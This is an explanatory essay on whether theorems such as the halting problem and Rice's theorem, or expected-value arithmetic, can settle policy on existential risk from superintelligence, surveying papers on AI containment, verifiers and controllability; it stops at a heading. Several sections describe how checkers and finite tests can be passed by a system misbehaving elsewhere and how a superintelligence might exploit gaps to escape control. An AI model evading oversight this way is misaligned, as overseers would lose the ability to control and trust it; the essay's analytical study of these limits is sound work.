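# Can mathematics alone settle how societies should plan for existential risk from AI?

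## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could pose such a risk, especially superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They disagree about what to do, and some people hold that mathematics already settles the matter. One person says that governments must ban superintelligence because a theorem rules out any general method of checking whether programs are safe. Another says that a short calculation of life expectancy favours building it fairly soon. The theorem and the arithmetic may both be correct, but the two people cannot both be right about policy.

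Versions of both arguments are in print. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed more than forty theorems and conjectures and concluded that nobody will ever obtain a proof of safety with a 100% guarantee. Yampolskiy is also among the writers who compare the development of such systems to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects that comparison and prefers another: risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

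(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, took the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Anyone can check the inequality in a line, so the dispute must be about something else. The advocate of a ban needs to show that the theorem covers the systems companies will actually build, and that a system without a perfect guarantee is too dangerous to have. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves think that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and they ask how much is enough, but none of their theorems settles that. The advocate of building soon needs the figures of 40 and 1,400 to be roughly right. He also needs a reason to count only the years of people now alive, as Bostrom's model does, and some account of who may take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. Bostrom acknowledges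 part of this in a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns that other important factors would have to be included before anyone could say which timeline is best overall.

Both advocates want to guide existential planning, which means deciding in advance what a society will do about existential risks, including what to build, delay, forbid, fund or insure against. Governments have begun to discuss it. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), an Australian minister argued that existing institutions probably spend too little on reducing extinction risk, because much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries, and because competition rewards capability more than safety.

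Even defining existential risk requires a judgement about value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that people who worry about extinction also worry about outcomes that leave humans alive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a nuclear war after which a small population never recovers technology. Grouping these outcomes with extinction requires judging that they are about as bad. How bad extinction is also depends on what makes a future good. If the goodness of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. Greaves finds it much less clear how bad extinction is on views that give weight mainly to people who exist anyway, or that put preventing suffering far above adding happiness.

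### Algorithms, the halting problem and Rice's theorem

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. A program is an algorithm written for a computer. Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that starts at zero and keeps adding one. It can be very hard to work out whether a longer program will finish. A method that always gave the answer would be very useful. For example, it would mechanically settle many mathematical conjectures, because a program that searches for a counterexample stops only if the conjecture is false.

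The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. To see why, suppose there were such an algorithm, H, which takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, D, that uses H. Given the text of some program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop; if H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

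Suppose D is run on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this run, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every instance.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers only behaviour, so an algorithm can still check whether a program's text contains the word "attack" by searching it. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will output that word on some input.

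The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, including ones like D that someone has built to defeat it. People can still often settle the question for a particular program, as with the countdown from ten, which clearly stops. The theorem also allows for a checker that may output "unknown". Engineers have written such tools, and they prove termination for moderately large industrial programs, including Windows device drivers. A cautious checker can approve only the programs it proves safe, but it will then reject some safe programs too.

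Ryan Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, applies the theorem to attempts to verify that AI systems are "aligned", meaning that they behave as people intend. He argues that such guarantees can never be total, and that anyone who deploys a system as though they were is making a false claim. His argument is right about a tool meant to verify arbitrary programs, but it does not rule out a proof about one particular system built so that people can check it.

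Results like Turing's and Rice's are formal limits, which are theorems that no method of a specified kind can do a specified task. Before basing policy on such a theorem, people need to check exactly which methods and which task it covers.

### Expected value

The arguments for building soon use expected value instead. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the results have values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + ….

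Suppose a town can build a flood wall for 2 million euros. Without the wall, there is a 2% chance of a flood that does 150 million euros of damage during the period the wall would last. The expected loss is 0.02 × 150 million, or 3 million euros, so a wall that is certain to work saves a million euros on average. If the chance of a flood is really 1%, the multiplication is just as correct, but the expected loss is 1.5 million euros and the wall costs more than it saves on average.

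Calculations about existential risk have the same weakness, and there is far less of a record from which to estimate the probabilities. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations of the value of reducing such risks often treat a cut in the risk over one period as a cut in the risk over all time, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations grow and shrink. He finds that correcting these mistakes brings the value substantially below the leading estimates.

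### Four questions to ask of each case

The first step is to state exactly what someone proved or calculated, because popular accounts often give a broader result than the original. In the flood wall example, the result is the product of two numbers. Turing proved that H does not exist.

The argument needs bridging assumptions, which are claims that tie a formal model to real systems and that the mathematics does not prove. The town assumes that past floods are a guide to future ones. Turing's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so anyone who applies it to a real computer assumes that the difference doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it, which they call a reduction. Dougherty observes that designers make a similar move when they treat hiring as a classification problem,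 and he writes that the formalism alone is not enough to establish whether the translation preserves what matters. The results of Bostrom's model depend heavily on its assumptions about future medicine. In another case he considers, success adds only 20 years of life, so that people can expect 60 years instead of 40. The acceptable risk of universal death then drops from 97% to about 33%, if the quality of life is no better than before.

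Both calculations include a value judgement that someone added. The town treats a euro of damage as equally bad whether it falls on a rich household or a poor one. Bostrom's 97% depends on leaving out everyone who has not yet been born. He acknowledges this, and notes that his 2003 work included future generations, in which case even very long delays could, in theory, be best if they lowered existential risk. He used the same general method both times but reached nearly opposite advice because he made a different choice about whose lives to count.

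Planning for existential risk raises the question of who decides and what gives them the authority. An engineer can calculate the expected loss from a flood, but the council decides how to spend the town's money. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, asks scholars to state the moral and empirical assumptions in their risk analyses openly and to make the judgement itself more democratic. It warns that the field could otherwise recommend responses that do humanity more harm than good. Expertise in estimating a danger does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it on other people, even if voters would judge such risks no better than specialists.

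### When mathematics could settle a choice

There are two situations in which mathematics could settle a choice without any contested value judgement.

One way mathematics can settle a question is by ruling out every option but one. Suppose a college has three exams to schedule, and every pair of exams has at least one student in common. It can book one, two or three time slots. With one or two slots, at least two exams must share a slot, and some student would have to sit both at once, so the college must book three. This argument rests on the requirement that nobody should have to sit two exams at once, which no one at the college disputes. It also rests on the list of options being complete. If the college could set a second version of one paper for the students who clash, two slots might be enough.

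The other situation is dominance, where one option is at least as good as every other on all the values and beliefs in dispute, and better on some. For example, a town might have to choose between two water filters. Filter A costs 80,000 euros and lets through one germ in a thousand, while filter B costs 100,000 euros and lets through one in a hundred. Some residents care mostly about money and others about health, and they disagree about how dirty the river is, but they should all choose A. If B cost 60,000 euros instead, they would no longer all agree, because B would be cheaper and A safer, and the town would have to decide how much cleaner water is worth. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, when several criteria conflict, analysis can generally discard the dominated options, but it usually leaves several options that no other beats on every criterion, and the decision-maker has to choose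 among them by preference.

These conditions are hard to meet. A proof that no perfect safety checker can exist rules out one option, but others may remain, such as a ban, a delay, an imperfect checker, or a narrower system that people can check. To arrive at a single policy, someone has to rule out all the others.

### Weinberg's trans-science

The difficulty is older than the debate about AI. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His main examples came from nuclear power.

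One of Weinberg's examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standards then allowed for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg estimated that testing this directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million at 60%. Even if a finite experiment found no effect, it could not prove that the dose was harmless.

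His other example was the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers draw a tree of the ways components might fail, put in measured failure rates, and arrive at a figure such as one accident per reactor in ten million years. Weinberg distrusted such figures for two reasons. Nobody can check so small a number by experience, because that would mean running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. There is also no proof that the tree includes every way of failing, so its completeness is a bridging assumption, as defined above. Weinberg counted it as science that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further counter-measures. Experts agree on this. They disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together, which he classed as a trans-scientific question.

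Weinberg also applied the word to questions of value, such as which branch of science deserves more money. He thought scientists should settle what they can by experiment and criticism. He favoured adversary hearings for disputed matters of fact that those methods could not settle, like the hearings of the American reactor licensing boards, where each side can question the other. He left it to politics to decide whether to go ahead with a project when people do not share the same values. He thought scientists had a special duty to say honestly where science ends, though he admitted that the border was "elusive".

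*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter published under the same title as Weinberg's paper and in the same journal, *Minerva*, called his distinction useful but objected that he had mixed questions that the methods of science can never answer with questions that scientists cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, and the later history of his first example supports it. Weinberg noted in 1972 that some indirect evidence suggested the harm from X-rays falls faster than the dose, though he thought it far from conclusive. According to Undark's *Of Science, Fear, and Nuclear Radiation* (2019), an American advisory council reviewed more than two dozen newer studies in 2018 and found that they added substantial weight to the case for using the existing model, in which harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses. Carol Marcus, a nuclear medicine physician who had petitioned regulators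 to relax the rules, said that the model was "based on hogwash". So evidence accumulated without an experiment on eight billion mice, though not enough to end the argument.

Planning for existential risk depends partly on whether a question is impossible to answer or only unanswered so far. Turing proved that H cannot exist, so no amount of research will produce it. The probability that a particular AI system causes a disaster may be unknown only for now, in which case a society can fund research and wait. Waiting has a drawback, however, because a technology is easiest to steer before people know its effects and hardest to steer afterward. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

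## The 2021 proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

In January 2021 the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to apply Turing's theorem directly to superintelligence. They assumed favourable conditions: engineers have sealed a superintelligence in an environment where it can hurt nobody, and experts can test it there before deciding whether to let it out. They argued that even then, no algorithm could tell the experts in every case whether it would be harmless outside.

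### From halting to harm

In the proof, a superintelligent machine is a program, R, that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. The *harming problem* is to determine, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. A solution would be an algorithm, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and is always right. The *control problem* is to block R if it would do harm and to let it run if it would not. The *containment problem* consists of the harming problem and the control problem.

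The checker must not harm anyone while it works, so it has to predict what R would do without letting R act on the outside world. A containment method must also allow every harmless run, so keeping the machine switched off forever would not count as a solution, even though it would protect people.

To prove that Harm cannot exist, the authors use a small program called HaltHarm. It accepts any program T, together with any input I for T:

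```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

Running T does no damage, because T is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world. The computer gets to the second line only if T finishes. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever. Anyone who had a perfect harm-checker could then write this:

```
Halts(T, I):
    if Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) outputs "yes":
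        output "T stops"
    otherwise:
        output "T runs forever"
```

Halts would solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist either. If T is the earlier program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture, HaltHarm is dangerous exactly when the conjecture is false.

The proof does not depend on what counts as harm. It would work equally well if the program's second line were "Print the letter A", so the result is a case of Rice's theorem.

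To apply this general theorem about programs to superintelligence, the authors assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, that it may receive any input those programs can take, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans. Their reason is that both the machine and the world are "arbitrarily complex". They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

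The assumption has a gap, because a machine might be able to run any program and also perform a harmful operation, while its designers have kept the two apart so that no program it runs can trigger the harm. The argument from HaltHarm would not apply to that machine, since it applies only to machines whose harmful acts can depend on whether an arbitrary program stops.

### What the authors and the press release concluded

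Alfonseca and colleagues drew a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They compare containment with checking source code, where people have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. They write that, in the best case, people will have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), lacks this concession. Its abstract called containment impossible in principle, which the 2021 abstract changed to "total containment" being impossible in principle.

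"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also points out that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, but people use their phones every day, confident that it won't. The paper expresses doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and says that computability theory cannot answer this question.

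"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is pessimistic about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers can do this only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. The paper claims that a superintelligence could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change under such restrictions. It does not prove this, and much of the later debate is about whether it is true. The paper adds that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can recognise superintelligence in every case, so people may not know when it has arrived.

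The Max Planck Society gave the public a stronger version of the result. Its press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible" and did not mention the small error rate. In the release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, explained that a containment algorithm might stop working without warning. People would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable.

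A time limit deals with much of this difficulty. The operators could keep a system locked up unless the checker approves it within a week. They would refuse some harmless systems, but they would not release a dangerous one because the checker was slow. If the checker also approves only what it can prove safe, like the cautious checkers described earlier, all its mistakes are false alarms. Whether such a checker is good enough depends on how much people value the systems it would refuse. The proof's definition of containment requires that every harmless run go ahead, which builds in the value judgement that a safe but useless arrangement is a failure.

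### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In February 2021, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They accepted the proof but objected to the popular accounts of it. If those accounts were right, they wrote, people would have to move money away from formal verification and AI safety research, since both fields would be attempting the impossible.

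Their main point is that the proof, like Turing's theorem, concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Researchers have also proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver problem, supports CSER here. The task is to find which very simple idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can do this for every number of states, and when the paper appeared mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People can sometimes solve an undecidable problem one instance at a time, although the instances of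 this one quickly become very hard.

Looking at a particular program is not always enough, however. HaltHarm is a particular program, only two lines long, but its input can be arbitrary, and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. Engineers who want a predictable AI therefore have to specify its code and also limit what it runs and what it does with the results. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that ran programs at random would hardly be superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

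CSER concedes that real AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice. It says programs can be very complex and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. The reply shows that the theorem does not make safety impossible, but not that anyone can predict what a large AI system will do, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to allow one.

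### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and two colleagues at a Brazilian aeronautics institute (2025) describe a possible design for more predictable AI. They assume that someone has written a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI, whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They recommend that engineers instead start with a few components that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that they have proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

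Their simplest example is an ordinary feed-forward neural network, which always finishes because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is L bits long, engineers could in theory run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and show each output to the judge. The question is therefore decidable, but the method is hopeless in practice, because an input of forty characters takes up 320 bits in a common encoding, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different inputs. Cleverer methods exist, but they also have limits. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. He adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

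Melo and colleagues prefer an easier method: running the judge on each output as it appears. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a dummy output that the judge is known to accept, so everything the system releases has the judge's approval. This takes extra computing time and produces some useless answers. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that writing one is the main practical difficulty. It is much harder to write a judge that detects harm to humanity than one that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1.

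The guarantee weakens when the network runs in a loop, as in AI agents, which plan, act, look at the result and plan again. The judge examines one output at a time, and a series of acceptable outputs may add up to something unacceptable. The loop may also never end. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter that stops it. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, few enough for a group of specialists to examine each one.

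They also propose giving the AI a goal that includes a penalty for running, which grows until it exceeds any possible reward and makes stopping the better choice. This works only if the AI pursues the goal its designers specified, and whether it does is the question the paper set out to answer. A counter outside the AI's control does not depend on the AI's goals.

The paper's title overstates its result. The authors write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. A system that must stop on schedule, use only approved components and give a dummy answer when in doubt is also less general than one without those limits. Alfonseca and colleagues would probably reply that such a system is no longer the kind of machine they had in mind. Whether people should want the more general kind is a separate question.

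### A theorem about any particular system

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove something that CSER's reply does not cover. They consider an AI system that receives instances of a task and either answers or outputs "don't know", and they define three terms:

- The system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, so that it answers each instance correctly or abstains.
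- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

Their theorem is that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. In the simplest version of the proof, the task is to determine whether programs always stop. Take any system A that always finishes and does not act at random, and use it to write a program G:

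```
G:
    if A outputs "G always stops":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A output that G always stops, G would loop forever and A's claim would be false. A safe system therefore never outputs this, so G always stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and be sure that G stops, which means they can solve a problem that A cannot.

The proof takes a given system A and builds from it a program G that A cannot handle, so it applies to the particular systems engineers work with. Retraining A to handle G does not help, because the new version has a new G. The problem also remains when computing time is limited, as it is on real computers. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but A must output "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost T steps. They also prove a version for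 systems that state probabilities and only need to be within 0.25 of the true value.

The result is less alarming than the 2025 title suggests, because "safe" means only that the system makes no false claims. A system that always outputs "don't know" is safe in this sense, and so is one that correctly explains how to make a poison. In the clearer version published for the 2026 FORC conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replace "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", and define trust relative to a particular group of people.

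The 2026 version also has a theorem about a system that checks whether programs ever enter certain "harmful" states. The system always finishes and never enters such a state itself. If it is accurate and trusted, there is a harmless program that people can prove harmless but the system cannot approve. The proof is like the one above, except that the program does harm if the system approves it.

For containment, this amounts to a false alarm about a program built from the checker itself. The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that one such failure disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan write that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that their result does not rule out a system that is accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning under looser definitions. They also speculate that general-purpose systems might one day have to deal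 with programs that call on them in this way. Even so, a society could have a checker that is accurate, trusted and better than any human on every program it is likely to check.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) is about AI systems that change their own code, but it first considers systems that stay the same. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of acceptable input-output behaviours, which some programs have and others lack. A universal alignment verifier is an algorithm that decides whether any given program's behaviour belongs to that set. His first theorem is that no such verifier can certify a highly expressive AGI while never being wrong, always giving an answer and finishing in a feasible time.

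He also answers Melo and colleagues, agreeing that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case it would take far too long. But a 1950 theorem by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can settle in general whether a property holds for all possible finite systems. He argues that a self-modifying AI might turn into any of these systems, so checking its present form is not enough.

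CSER's objection also applies to this part of the paper, since the definition of the verifier includes the word "arbitrary". Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, likewise argue from Gödel and Turing that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system will behave unpredictably. As in the 2021 paper, the argument applies to advanced AI only if one assumes that such systems must be that expressive.

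Gumbau Mezquita's main new theorem concerns programs that change. Suppose a computable rule turns each program into its next version, and programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike. Suppose also that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, that its next version is also unsafe, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will be safe exactly when the current one is. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

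That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which again concerns all programs. One of his own examples is the property of giving an answer to every input. A program could answer 0 to every input, then rewrite itself to answer 1, then 2, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version answers every input. The same rewriting rule might break other programs without affecting this proof. A real AI system would be far harder to reason about, but the theorem does not rule out doing so.

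Another of his theorems matters more in practice. It concerns checkers that look only at a system's behaviour on a finite set of test inputs and approve the system whenever all of that behaviour is correct. For each such checker, there is an evolving system that passes at every stage while misbehaving on other inputs. A perfect test record, however long, therefore cannot prove that a system always behaves correctly. CSER's objection does not apply here, because the result holds for each particular checker. The theorem does not cover proofs based on the program's code, which can establish a property without testing every input, just as one can prove Pythagoras' theorem without measuring every right-angled triangle.

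### Which policies remain

The theorems rule out some policies. A government cannot license AI programs using one automatic test that can be run on any program, always gives a verdict and is never wrong. It also cannot treat a finite number of passed tests as proof that a system is safe, or expect one algorithm to determine for every self-modifying system whether it will stay safe after its next change.

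Many policies remain, and Gumbau Mezquita describes what several of them would sacrifice:

| Option | What people give up |
|---|---|
| Allow the system to change itself only in a few fixed ways | Some of its capacity to improve |
| Require a proof of safety before each action | Safe actions whose proofs are too long |
| Halt the system after each change until it passes a new check | Speed and availability |
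| Let it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead | Awareness of long-term consequences |
| Cut it off from networks and physical equipment | Much of what it could do in the world |
| Accept a statistical guarantee, such as 99.9% confidence | Certainty, since a failure may lie just outside the tests |

He also considers having one AGI supervise another, and argues that the supervisor would need a supervisor in turn, without end.

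A ban also remains possible, but so does going ahead and accepting some risk. Yampolskiy uses results of this kind to argue for a moratorium. Gumbau Mezquita writes that no universal theorem can establish in advance whether a particular system will ever fail in the way his proofs allow, because that is an empirical question.

To keep out every dangerous system, one regulator could refuse any system that nobody has proved safe, even though this would exclude many useful ones. Another might license a system with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster because it could help cure diseases. Both could accept every theorem described here and still disagree about how much risk the benefits justify, and no theorem settles who should decide that. Großmann argues that technical work on alignment should complement, not replace, political and institutional measures.

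## The argument from unpredictability to a ban on superintelligence

Anyone who refuses every AI system that nobody has proved safe will probably end up refusing superintelligence altogether. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has written several papers that lead toward this conclusion. Together with the essays that build on them, they suggest the following argument:

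1. No person can predict everything that a system smarter than any person will do.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a system is safe without predicting everything it will do.
3. So nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence is safe.
4. When everyone's survival is at stake, anything less than guaranteed safety is unacceptable.
5. A ban would prevent superintelligence at an acceptable cost, and nothing milder would be enough.
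6. So governments should ban superintelligence.

Statements 3 and 6 follow from the others, so an opponent of the ban has to reject at least one of statements 1, 2, 4 and 5. Of those four, only statement 1 comes with a proof.

### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

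For example, in 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have beaten Kasparov by playing them, but even Deep Blue's developers could not predict them all.

However, the proof covers only predictions that people make by their own judgement. A person with a copy of the program could work out every move without understanding chess, either by following the program by hand, given enough years, or, more practically, by running the copy on the same position. Neither method would make her a grandmaster. Engineers can likewise learn a lot about an AI system by running a copy in a sealed environment and watching it, but by Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about finite tests, even a perfect record there would not be a guarantee.

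The proof also concerns exact actions, not results. Deep Blue's developers did not know its next move, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would beat an ordinary player than that it would make any particular move. Yampolskiy accepts this and gives other examples. Physicists can predict how a gas will behave without following its atoms. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids behave so irregularly that their exact behaviour can be found only by running them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict their large-scale behaviour with a simpler model.

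In the chess example, people predict that Deep Blue will win because its developers wanted it to. By the same reasoning, humans would lose to a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with human survival. Such predictions depend on knowing the system's goals. Yampolskiy assumes for the sake of argument that people know them, but nobody has a reliable way to read the goals of a large AI system from its code.

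Deep Blue, however, is a counterexample to statement 2. Its developers could be sure that it would not injure the spectators without predicting its moves, because it could only choose legal chess moves, all of which were harmless.

This kind of guarantee is harder to get for more capable systems. Yampolskiy borrows the idea of "strong cognitive uncontainability" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. A system has this property if it can win by using facts people do not know and options they could not have imagined. Any list of its dangerous actions would be incomplete, as Weinberg suspected engineers' lists of reactor failures were. This is a serious worry about a superintelligence acting freely in the world, but it is a bridging assumption and not part of the proof. *Unpredictability of AI* ends by saying that AI can never be completely safe, but that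 people can still try to make it safer.

### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020) asks in *On Controllability of AI* how humanity could stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

He starts with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, he writes, but nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable, even in principle. This is a fair complaint about the field, but the lack of such a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable. He is inconsistent on this point, stating in the introduction that the control problem is not solvable but later writing that nobody knows its status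 "with any degree of confidence".

Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that people use "impossible" both for what someone has disproved from stated axioms and for what they cannot see any way to do. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, and one working design would refute it.

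Some of the formal arguments prove very little about danger. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* repeats one, credited to Yampolskiy, about a machine that must carry out explicit orders. If someone tells it "Disobey this order", it can obey only by disobeying, so no machine can follow every possible order. But a machine that says it can't follow this order has not endangered anybody.

### Why "no partial safety" is a value judgement

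Statement 4 turns a result about guarantees into an argument for a ban. *On Controllability of AI* puts it bluntly, saying "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence may be at stake.

This could be a factual claim. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that any solution will be only probabilistic, and that a superintelligence will be clever enough to exploit the smallest hole. On this view, a system that is 99% safe is unsafe. Hunt is right that engineers should not estimate a prison's strength by how often ordinary prisoners escape. But if the 1% is the probability that the prison has any hole the cleverest possible prisoner could find, then that prisoner has a 1% chance of escaping, not 100%. Hunt's point is a reason to distrust optimistic estimates, but it does not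 make every risk above zero equally bad.

The remaining step is a judgement about which risks are worth taking. Suppose everyone agreed that a certain AI system had one chance in a billion of killing all eight billion people alive, and that it would otherwise cure a disease that kills a million people a year. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the system would kill eight people and save a million a year. Statement 4 would still forbid it. Someone might agree with the prohibition because extinction would also deprive all future generations of their lives, or because nobody has the right to take such a gamble for others. Another person might think it monstrous to refuse the cure. More mathematics would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the probabilities.

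Jan Leike, who was head of AI safety at OpenAI when Hunt interviewed him, rejected the demand for perfection. He told Hunt that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that where the bar lies depends on how the technology develops. His answer does not settle who should set the bar, and it is not obvious that a company's own head of safety should.

Hunt also describes a friendly debate with Yampolskiy, who thought that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. They accept the same limits on prediction, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten billion, so the estimates can't come from those limits.

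With numbers like these, the argument for a ban doesn't need statement 4. If a 2% chance of control means a 98% chance that everyone dies, building superintelligence is a bad choice even under Bostrom's simplest model, in which building is worthwhile at a risk of up to about 97%. The case for a ban can therefore rest on a high estimate of the risk instead of a refusal to accept any risk. Many supporters argue this way, but they then have to defend the estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed a call for prohibition, wants the risk of everyone dying to be very low before anyone builds superintelligence. "Not zero," he adds in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but far lower than it is now.

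### Precaution and ruin

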